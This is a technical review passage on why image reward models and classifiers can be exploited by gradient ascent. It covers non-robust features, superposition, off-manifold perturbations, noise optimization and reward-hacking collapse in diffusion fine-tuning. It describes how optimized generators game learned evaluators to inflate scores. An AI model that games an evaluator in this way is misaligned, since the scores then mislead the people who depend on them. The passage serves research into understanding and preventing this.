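The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. Many image reward models are vision transformers, which have these connections. More recent evidence covers networks with and without them. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same but the larger versions had real extra detail. They trained 192 networks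 on three tasks, with four architectures and four levels of protection, from none to adversarial training.

For each task and image size, they took the most robust network and measured the distortion (mean squared change per pixel) needed to fool it on 90% of images. The largest images had 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so under a pure $\sqrt{d}$ law, the distortion would fall by a factor of 39. It fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and by more than 20 for the task of identifying which AI generator made a picture. The trend is therefore in the predicted direction but weaker than the simple theory implies, at least for these protected networks.

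Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger where a classifier relies on weak cues, as it must when telling one AI generator from another. Preferences between two competent pictures may also depend on weak cues, so the effect could be stronger in aesthetic reward models too. The study included no such models.

Targeted attacks, which reward maximization resembles, needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times as much distortion as untargeted ones, depending on the task and the image size. But the distortion they needed also fell as images got larger, so having to push the score in one particular direction gives little protection.

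Researchers still dispute why larger inputs are easier to attack. One family of theories relies on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills a fair part of the space. If images of each class were spread widely enough, every classifier would be vulnerable, however well it was trained. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows, which makes it too small for the theories to guarantee vulnerability on real images. Their volume estimates are rough because they had to generate tens of thousands of altered copies of a few hundred images per class. Their results don't settle whether larger inputs are easier to attack mainly because of geometry combined with real data, or because of the architecture of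 neural networks.

If geometry makes the errors unavoidable, a better reward model can only delay the hacking. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images are evidence that the errors are avoidable, since copying pixels made networks more vulnerable without making the classes any harder to separate.

### What counts is where the policy can move

A policy can exploit an evaluator's error only if it can move its output in the direction of that error. The relevant number is therefore the effective output dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which changes to the policy's weights can move its output. The size of the evaluator's input is only an upper limit on this number. An image generator whose only weight sets the brightness has an effective output dimension of one, however many pixels the image has.

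Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the effect of such a restriction directly. They ran projected gradient descent against image classifiers but let the attack change only a random part of the input, such as a random subset of pixel values. The success rate turned out to depend on a single quantity,

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{1/q},$$

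where $k$ is the number of dimensions the attacker controls and $\epsilon$ is the size limit. The exponent depends on how the limit measures size. For a cap on the change in each pixel, $q=1$, so controlling a tenth of the dimensions is like having a tenth of the budget. For a limit on the overall length of the change, $q=2$, and the same attacker keeps about a third. A linear classifier obeys this rule exactly on average, and Godfrey and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet follows it closely.

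Success dropped markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions, probably because the full attack has far more power than it needs. Controlling even a small share can be enough if the optimizer can change each coordinate more. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack called SimBA that succeeds more than 98% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet picture, about 1% of the total.

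Image generators such as Stable Diffusion have a bottleneck of this kind. The denoising network works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture with 16,384 numbers, and a separate decoder expands the latent into pixels. If the evaluator shrinks the result to 224 by 224, its input has 150,528 numbers, but near any given picture the generator can move them in at most 16,384 independent directions, or 11% as many. A random subspace of this size would contain $\sqrt{16{,}384/150{,}528}$, or 33%, of the input gradient's length, so a step of a given length would raise the score a third as much as it would if every pixel could change freely.

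But a decoder is trained to draw real images, so its directions are not random, and it can easily vary the things that differ between real images, such as shape, colour and texture. In the toy evaluator, a random subspace reduces the true and false slopes equally, whereas a decoder could preserve the true direction and lose most of the error coordinates.

| What the policy can change | Gradient length it keeps | False share of the gain |
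|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, $d=150{,}528$ | 100% | 94% |
| A random subspace of 16,384 dimensions | 33% | 94% |
| The true direction and 16,383 error coordinates | 41% | 62% |

The last row assumes that the surviving error slopes are no steeper than the rest, which is doubtful. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that an attack's success within a subspace depends on how well the subspace lines up with the input gradients, as well as on its size. A small subspace that contains most of the gradient is nearly as useful to an attacker as the full space, and even a large one is useless if it is at right angles to the gradient.

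Smooth, image-like changes seem to work well as attacks. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricted attacks to low frequencies, which are patterns that vary gradually across an image, and found adversarial examples to be much denser there than among unrestricted changes. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) attributed the advantage to which frequencies were kept rather than to the smaller number of dimensions. The defences it tested were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks, which suggests they had blocked only fine-grained noise.

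*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) provides an even closer parallel, because it uses an autoencoder to learn a good subspace for attacks. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and Stable Diffusion's decoder is the half that reconstructs. The paper suggests that such subspaces carry over between networks because networks trained on natural images learn similar low-level features. A decoder may therefore filter out much of the invisible noise but preserve an evaluator's errors about textures and lighting. Determining how much a particular decoder protects would require measuring how much of the evaluator's gradient remains after it is backpropagated through the decoder, and how much of that remainder is false.

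Dohmatob and colleagues showed that when a few shared directions account for much of the gradients' variation, attacks on most inputs can succeed within a small subspace. This helps explain why universal patterns like those of Poursaeed and colleagues work. The shared directions are probably also the easiest for a generator to exploit across many prompts.

### Realistic images have few dimensions

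The obvious objection to all this counting is that pictures do not really have 150,528 dimensions. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured an effective dimension from the variances $\lambda_j$ of a set of images along its principal directions:

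$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and $d$ if the variation is equal in every direction. For natural photographs of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms, it was only about 20. A policy restricted to such photographs would have very few directions in which to accumulate errors.

However, the set of images that evaluators score highly is far larger than the set of natural photographs. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and used gradient ascent to raise CLIP's similarity score between the image and a caption. CLIP is a network that matches pictures with text, and the OpenCLIP-H network behind HPSv2 and PickScore belongs to the same family. They stopped at a similarity of 0.6, about twice what a real photograph gets for a short caption. The resulting images looked like noise, and their effective dimension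 was above 135,000. A caption of random letters gave practically the same result. The dimension partly reflects the starting points, because each run started from different noise, but it does mean that almost any starting point is close to an image that CLIP rates very highly.

The objection therefore makes the problem more precise but doesn't remove it. Preference data constrain an evaluator along the few directions in which real images vary, and much less along the others. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes adversarial examples to this gap. As Salvatore and colleagues summarize its account, the boundary between two classes tilts until it runs close to the data along directions in which the data barely vary. The error slopes in the toy evaluator can survive training for a similar reason, since hardly any training images would expose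 them.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 classifiers that all take the same 3,072 input numbers. For each class, the set of images that the most vulnerable network confidently accepted had an effective dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 250 for the most robust. The more robust a network was, the lower this dimension tended to be and the further a random image had to move before the network accepted it. Input size cannot explain these differences because it was the same for every network. The toy example can explain them if robust training makes the error slopes smaller or confines them to fewer coordinates.

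### Large moves are not linear

The linear argument covers only small changes, but reward training can change an entire image. Even for small changes, the argument is incomplete. Salvatore and colleagues note that attacks with many small steps succeed more often than attacks with one big step, which shouldn't happen if the score were linear over that distance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by tracing how a network's output changes as its input moves along a straight line. It found that normal images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was much less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

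Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, they found that gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even for attacks with many steps. Both results can be true, because in a network made of many small linear pieces, a small change to the input may cross dozens of pieces without the overall slope changing much.

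A policy can exploit a less linear evaluator than a single-step attack can, because each update recomputes the gradient at the policy's current outputs. The counting argument therefore has to hold only locally, at each update. Curvature can still affect how the gains accumulate. If the error slopes keep their direction over long distances, the policy can keep raising its score by adding more of the same pattern to its pictures. If they change direction quickly, successive steps undo part of each other's false gain, and the evaluator is harder to exploit than its gradient at any single picture suggests. The toy evaluator's slopes never change direction, so it describes the worst case, and its 94% is better read as a warning about the first steps than as a prediction for a whole training run.

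## Which features of the evaluator does the gradient amplify?

The toy evaluator had thousands of small error slopes, but the example didn't explain where such slopes come from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that many of them reflect real patterns in the data, rather than accidents of training that a better evaluator would lack. In its account, these patterns predict the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change to an image can reverse them. If this is right, an evaluator could learn its dataset correctly and still be easy to exploit.

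### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$, such as all changes too small to see:

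$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful but non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation.

A linear feature is fragile when real images barely vary along its direction in pixel space. Let $f$ measure how far an image lies along a given direction, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the dataset along it. Dividing $f$ by $s$ gives it variance one, so the scaled feature changes by $1/s$ for each unit the image moves in that direction. An attacker who can move the image a distance $\epsilon$ can therefore lower its correlation with the label from $\rho$ to $\rho-\epsilon/s$. Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, a feature with $s$ below $\epsilon$ is non-robust however well it predicts the label.

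Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such patterns, because the loss falls whenever the classifier uses something that predicts the label.

### The relabelling experiment

To show that attacks exploit patterns of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on almost nothing else.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. They picked a target class for each training image and used projected gradient descent to alter the image slightly, until the classifier assigned it to that class.
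3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats.
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the new dataset and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the alterations had exploited only quirks specific to the original classifier, the new classifier would have learned nothing that works on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

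| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest accuracies but is the strongest evidence. Under the fixed rule, every dog image gets the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned what dogs look like would get nearly every test image wrong. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have relied largely on the alterations.

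Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-rule dataset. The designs that learned the most from it were also the ones the original adversarial examples fooled most often. This suggests that attacks work on several networks because they have learned the same fragile patterns. Two reward models trained on similar data could share exploits for the same reason.

### Features or bugs?

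An attack towards "cat" might leave a faint trace of features that people would also recognize as cat-like, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the random-target result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the random-target dataset using only ten features that he could prove robust. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On the fixed-rule dataset the same method got 6.81%, worse than guessing, so Goh found it plausible that non-robust features produced most of that result.

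Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that other adversarial examples contain no useful features. He changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, kept giving the right label. His examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time, while the ordinary attack fooled the target 99.6% of the time and a fresh network 52.1%. A classifier trained on his examples under the fixed rule got only 2.5% of ordinary images right. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out such bugs, only to show that fixing them would leave the non-robust features in place.

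Nakkiran also produced bugs by letting a network overfit noisy data. The network had to tell black images from white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand a change of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its classification of almost every test image. The effect depended on both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. Preference labels are much noisier than the labels in this task, since ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. A reward model trained long enough to fit every recorded choice might therefore develop steep slopes that match no real pattern.

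In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, and then tried to measure how common bugs are compared with features. They trained four more copies of a network and checked whether each successful attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. With changes of at most 3/255 of the pixel range, 39.6% of successful attacks barely affected the copies, which marks them as bugs. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. Reward training usually doesn't limit how much an image can change, so it probably exploits features much more than bugs.

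Crawford and colleagues then tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it cut the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to manipulate the network's features still had a length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. If reward models behave similarly, the smoothing that Kim and Sim recommend might stop gradient ascent from exploiting bugs but leave most non-robust features exploitable.

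Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a separate objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features are useful for classification but of little use for training other kinds of model, including diffusion models, and they regard these features as shortcuts specific to learning from labels. A reward model also learns from labels, so the finding doesn't make it any safer. But it suggests that a diffusion model may not have learned to draw many of these patterns before reward training begins.

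### Features that share neurons

Ilyas and colleagues locate the fragility in the data. A more recent account locates it in how networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features can't all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the layer's activity is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. When every direction has length one, reading out feature $j$ gives

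$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,v_j^\top v_i.$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is small for an ordinary image, which activates few features. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference has the same sign, so that it adds up. This is the same argument as the one about many small errors, applied inside the network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also split the activity of a real image classifier, ResNet-18, into separate features and found that a multi-step attack raised the average number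 of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. However, they could not vary the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause. They trained small networks with fewer dimensions than classes and calculated the best attack from the feature directions. Attacks found by gradient ascent pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

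The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. In a network without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the correlation to 0.79, because the network then used only a few of its dimensions.

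The two accounts may fit together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones, so fewer features had to share dimensions. But the setup made this outcome very likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attack was several times larger than any weak feature could be.

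Superposition would let features that had nothing to do with the annotators' choices affect a reward model's score. If the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activity, $r=w^\top h$, then feature $i$, with direction $v_i$, changes the score at a rate of $w^\top v_i$, which is nonzero unless $v_i$ is at right angles to $w$.

### How the gradient weights what a reward model has learned

A reward model trained on comparisons learns whatever separates winning images from losing ones. If people tend to choose pictures with richer colour, finer detail or a glossier finish, each of these features raises the score. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) consider visual reward models more prone to such shortcuts than language reward models.

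The gradient doesn't amplify these patterns in proportion to their importance. Suppose the reward model adds up features with learned weights, $r(x)=\sum_j w_j f_j(x)$, and the features' gradients are at right angles to each other. A small step $\eta$ along the input gradient then raises the score by

$$\eta\sum_j w_j^2\,\lVert\nabla f_j(x)\rVert^2.$$

For the linear features above, $\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert=1/s_j$, so each feature contributes in proportion to $(w_j/s_j)^2$.

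Let composition have $w=1$ and $s=1$, and let gloss have $w=0.3$ and $s=0.1$, so gloss matters less and the dataset's images differ little in it. If the two vary independently, composition accounts for 92% of the variation in score across the dataset and gloss for 8%. But gloss provides 90% of the gain from a gradient step. Ascent would therefore mostly add gloss even if the reward model were entirely right about how much gloss matters in its training images.

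A real generator's Jacobian also filters the gradient. An imperceptible pattern may therefore contribute little even if the evaluator's score rises very steeply with it, while gloss and saturation contribute a lot because a generator can add them to any picture.

### Three kinds of exploitable pattern

Discussions of reward hacking often merge three kinds of pattern that would respond to different remedies.

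The gradient can amplify **fragile patterns that people can't see**, which produces adversarial examples in the strict sense. Kim and Sim claim that tiny pixel changes can raise a reward model's score. Salvatore and colleagues got CLIP to match any caption they chose to images that looked like noise, and people couldn't see whatever CLIP detected in them.

The gradient can amplify **visible patterns that are good only in moderation**. *GARDO* lists extreme saturation as one way generators exploit reward models. The recurring spots of light in Sorokin and colleagues' pictures may be another case, since one such light can improve a photograph. Suppose that true quality depends on saturation $u$ as $u-u^2/2$, which peaks at $u=1$, but that all the training images lie between 0 and 0.5. The best straight-line fit over that range is off by at most about 0.02 there. At $u=3$ the line gives a score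 of about 2.3, while true quality has fallen to −1.5. This error isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the line is smooth and tiny changes to an image barely change the score.

**Biased labels.** Here the reward model predicts the annotators' choices correctly, but those choices don't measure what the developers wanted. If annotators picked the prettier picture even when it ignored part of the prompt, a perfect model of their choices would score that picture higher. Biased labels could partly explain the similar faces in Sorokin and colleagues' pictures. Someone comparing two pictures for one prompt can't record that the generator draws the same face for all the other prompts, so each picture may deserve its high score.

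| Kind of pattern | Would annotators agree with the high score? | Likely effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile and invisible | No | Removes much of the problem |
| Good only in moderation | Only up to a point | Little, because the exploit is a large change |
| Biased labels | Yes | None |

*GARDO* trained generators on one reward and compared its ranking of each picture with the rankings from ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Penalizing only the roughly 10% of pictures that the training reward ranked furthest above the other two was enough to prevent hacking. This comparison can't detect a bias common to all three, so most of the harm probably came from errors they did not share. Those errors were not necessarily fragile patterns, because evaluators also disagree when they measure different things. For example, one of the training rewards only checked whether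 text in the picture was legible.

### The test with robust classifiers

If the evaluator's features are why ascent produces unnatural-looking images, the same ascent on an evaluator with different features should produce natural-looking ones. Adversarially trained classifiers provide a test. Before each update, their training replaces every image with a slightly altered version, chosen to increase the classifier's loss the most, so patterns that small alterations can reverse stop being useful.

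In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran gradient ascent on individual features of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. They started from photographs or random noise, without the blurring or other constraints that feature visualization usually needs. With the normal network, ascent strongly activated the features, but the images often still resembled their starting points or showed patterns that meant nothing to people. With the robust network, recognizable objects and textures appeared, and each feature produced the same concept from different starting points. Because the optimizer was the same for both networks, ascent alone doesn't explain the meaningless patterns.

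The benefit extended far beyond the small alterations used in training. This matters for reward models because a generator's outputs can change a lot during its training.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same approach to generate images. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of one class, then raised that class's score with projected gradient descent. The resulting pictures were varied and recognizable, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

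Their measurements also show that robust training doesn't remove every false gain. On the Inception Score, which uses another classifier's predictions to measure how recognizable and varied the images are, the pictures scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, they did much worse than BigGAN, scoring 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of the classifier behind that score.

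Gradients from robust classifiers also improve the images made by diffusion models. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier's input gradient to steer each denoising step, and got better images with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. This method changes the image but leaves the generator's weights fixed, so it doesn't test the effects of long reward training.

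Removing fragile features from the training data protects a network less than adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to rebuild each training image to contain mainly the features that network relied on, then trained a new network normally on the rebuilt images. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way had 42.2% accuracy under attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normal network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, against 61.6% with adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on rebuilt images had reverted to using fragile features, apparently because a network can build robust features out of fragile ones. Cleaner preference data may therefore not be enough to make a reward model robust.

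Adversarially trained classifiers can still rely on an image's background. Santurkar and colleagues used these classifiers to turn images of horses into images of zebras, but some had learned to tell the two animals apart by their backgrounds. Raising the zebra score with those classifiers changed the background instead of the horse.

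## Do the exploited outputs leave the range of realistic ones?

A picture of a horse against a zebra background can fool a classifier and still look like an ordinary photograph, whereas the noise that CLIP matched to captions looks nothing like one. Both inputs get inflated scores, but a remedy for one may not work for the other. Keeping a generator close to real images should rule out the noise, but it won't rule out realistic pictures that the evaluator overrates.

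### Along the manifold and away from it

The data manifold is the thin set of realistic inputs inside the space of all possible inputs. Starting from a photograph, a few directions in pixel space lead to other realistic photographs, for instance with warmer light or a slightly turned head. These are the tangent directions. The directions at right angles to them lead to static and artefacts. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent directions, the evaluator's input gradient splits into two parts:

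$$g=g_\parallel+g_\perp,\qquad g_\parallel=Pg,\qquad g_\perp=(I-P)g.$$

A small step $\eta$ along $g$ raises the score by $\eta\big(\lVert g_\parallel\rVert^2+\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2\big)$, and only the $g_\parallel$ term comes from moving towards other realistic pictures.

Preference data constrain $g_\parallel$ much more than $g_\perp$, and a linear evaluator $r(x)=w^\top x$ shows why. Suppose that its training images all lie in a flat subspace. Each step of training on preferences changes $w$ by multiples of $x_{\text{better}}-x_{\text{worse}}$, which also lie in the subspace. The part of $w$ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. The effect is less clear-cut in a deep network, because the same weights affect both parts of the gradient. Still, the example is consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' suspicion that gradients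 away from the training points return to what they were at initialization.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasizes that there are many of these unconstrained directions. When the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, nearly all directions lead off it.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Testing this account requires a dataset whose manifold is known. Stutz, Hein and Schiele built one for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts by known amounts. They ran projected gradient descent on the pixels, then looked for the realistic letter nearest to each adversarial image. It was almost always the original letter, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

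They also attacked the settings that generate a letter, rather than its pixels, which keeps the result on the manifold. This attack found on-manifold adversarial examples, but they were significantly harder to find. On real datasets, where a trained generator approximated the true manifold, the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell along with the ordinary test error, but that of the pixel attack hardly changed unless they used adversarial training. If reward models behave like these small classifiers, more preference data should reduce the number of realistic pictures they overrate but do little to prevent off-manifold exploits.

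Even a very accurate evaluator can make errors on realistic inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but gradient ascent constrained to the sphere still found some. These errors were an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

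They proved that this closeness is partly unavoidable. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions this is 0.10, wherever on the sphere the errors lie.

Real images are less constrained. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and is 6.59 away on average. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry requires. Their attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues estimated the effective dimension of photographs of one kind of scene at about 20. The two dimension figures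 measure different things, but they suggest that on-manifold errors of this kind may be less of a problem for natural photographs than for the spheres.

### Ascent through a generator

Gradient ascent on a generator's input code $z$, as in the 2016 feature-visualization method, is a practical way to stay near the data manifold. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) compared ascent on the code with ascent on the data coordinates, using a toy problem where the data lie on a helix in three-dimensional space. All 1,000 runs of each kind reached the target confidence, but the median final distance from the helix was 0.01 for ascent on the code and 2.34 for ascent on the coordinates.

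A small step on the code moves the output by

$$\Delta x\approx\eta\,J_zJ_z^\top g,\qquad J_z=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z},$$

which has the same form as the effect of a weight update, with the code in place of the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a well-trained normalizing flow (an invertible generator), $J_zJ_z^\top$ shrinks $g_\perp$ towards zero as the data manifold gets thinner. The step then follows $g_\parallel$ almost alone. Generators that aren't invertible need stronger assumptions.

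One of their experiments comes close to reward maximization. They tried to increase the output of a network that counts pedestrians in pictures of a shopping mall. Ascent on the pixels raised the count without adding any people, and a separately trained counter did not reproduce the increase. Ascent on the code drew new pedestrians at the edges of the picture or around dark areas, and the second network counted them too.

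This doesn't make every result genuine. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compared several methods that search a generator's code and found that many of their images were on-manifold adversarial examples. The paper attributes these to distance measures based on pixels or non-robust features. Removing $g_\perp$ leaves any errors in $g_\parallel$ in place.

### A frozen generator can still produce the wrong picture

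Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to diffusion models in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. They kept the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fixed and used the reward gradient to adjust the noise for each picture. They adjusted both the initial noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each of 50 steps, more than 800,000 numbers in total.

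The outputs still drifted. In a toy model that had learned to draw points on a ring, every point had left the ring after 1,000 steps. With the prompt "black duck" and average pixel brightness as the reward, 50 steps produced a white duck.

Tang and colleagues trace this to noise that the sampler would practically never draw. A diffusion model learns from random Gaussian noise, so its errors may be large on anything else, such as a vector of zeros. Their remedy cuts the noise vector $z$ into many short pieces and checks whether the pieces average roughly zero and have the right variances and correlations. Standard inequalities turn the two deviations into bounds, $p_1$ and $p_2$, on the probability that random noise would deviate as much. The method then maximizes

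$$r\big(f(z)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(\Pi z)+\log p_2(\Pi z)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\Pi$ shuffles the order of the numbers, so that a pattern can't hide in one particular arrangement.

A test of the penalty rewarded bright pictures for prompts about black animals and dark pictures for prompts about white ones. With the penalty, pictures matched their prompts better throughout the optimization, and stopping the unpenalized version early did not fully reproduce the benefit. However, a picture of a white duck is still realistic, even if it is unlikely for the prompt "black duck". The reward was based on average brightness, an exact formula with no learned errors to exploit, so this test shows drift under a badly chosen reward rather than an adversarial attack.

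The problem was milder with learned reward models. The noise became improbable much more slowly, and when Tang and colleagues maximized the LAION aesthetic score, the penalty for improbable noise stopped the HPSv2 and PickScore ratings from falling. But even with the penalty, ten minutes of optimization per image raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 10.68. The scale ends at 10, so the predictor must have been extrapolating beyond any rating a person could give.

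Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that no restriction on the noise is enough, because tiny changes to the noise can produce very different pictures. When they asked Direct Noise Optimization for a fly and maximized the aesthetic score, it returned a high-scoring picture with no fly.

The geometry of the spheres helps explain how this can happen. Random noise with 835,584 numbers almost always has a length close to 914, so it lies near a sphere of that radius. Suppose only one noise vector in a million produces a picture without a fly. By the Gaussian version of Gilmer and colleagues' bound, the nearest such vector is on average at most 4.8 away from a random starting point. Changing the noise by about half a percent of its length can therefore be enough to remove the fly, and the new noise can look just as random as the old. Best-of-N would need around a million samples to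 find such a picture.

Zhai and colleagues instead penalize an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved from the one the original noise would give. People preferred the resulting pictures to those from methods such as Direct Noise Optimization 80.3% of the time.

### Training the weights

Reward training changes the generator itself. While the weights are still close to their pretrained values, gains in reward can reflect real improvement, or at least come from realistic outputs. But Dombrowski and colleagues' guarantee depends on the generator matching the data, and nothing in the reward preserves that match as the weights move away from those values.

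Collapse can occur without such drift off the manifold. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that collapse is the optimum of unrestricted reward maximization. For a prompt $c$, the average reward of any image distribution $p(x\mid c)$ can't exceed the reward of the best image, $x^*$, and equals it only if all the probability is on $x^*$ or on images that tie with it. Random dropout in the reward model doesn't prevent collapse, because averaging over the dropout gives another reward function with its own best image.

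Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, and reject Clark and colleagues' suggestion that it comes from deficiencies in reward models. Their proof supports a narrower claim, that diversity disappears at the optimum even for a reward model that judges every image correctly. It doesn't show that $x^*$ is a bad picture, or that training reaches the optimum quickly. It also allows the best image to differ between prompts, unless the evaluator ignores the prompt, as the LAION predictor does, in which case one image is best for all of them.

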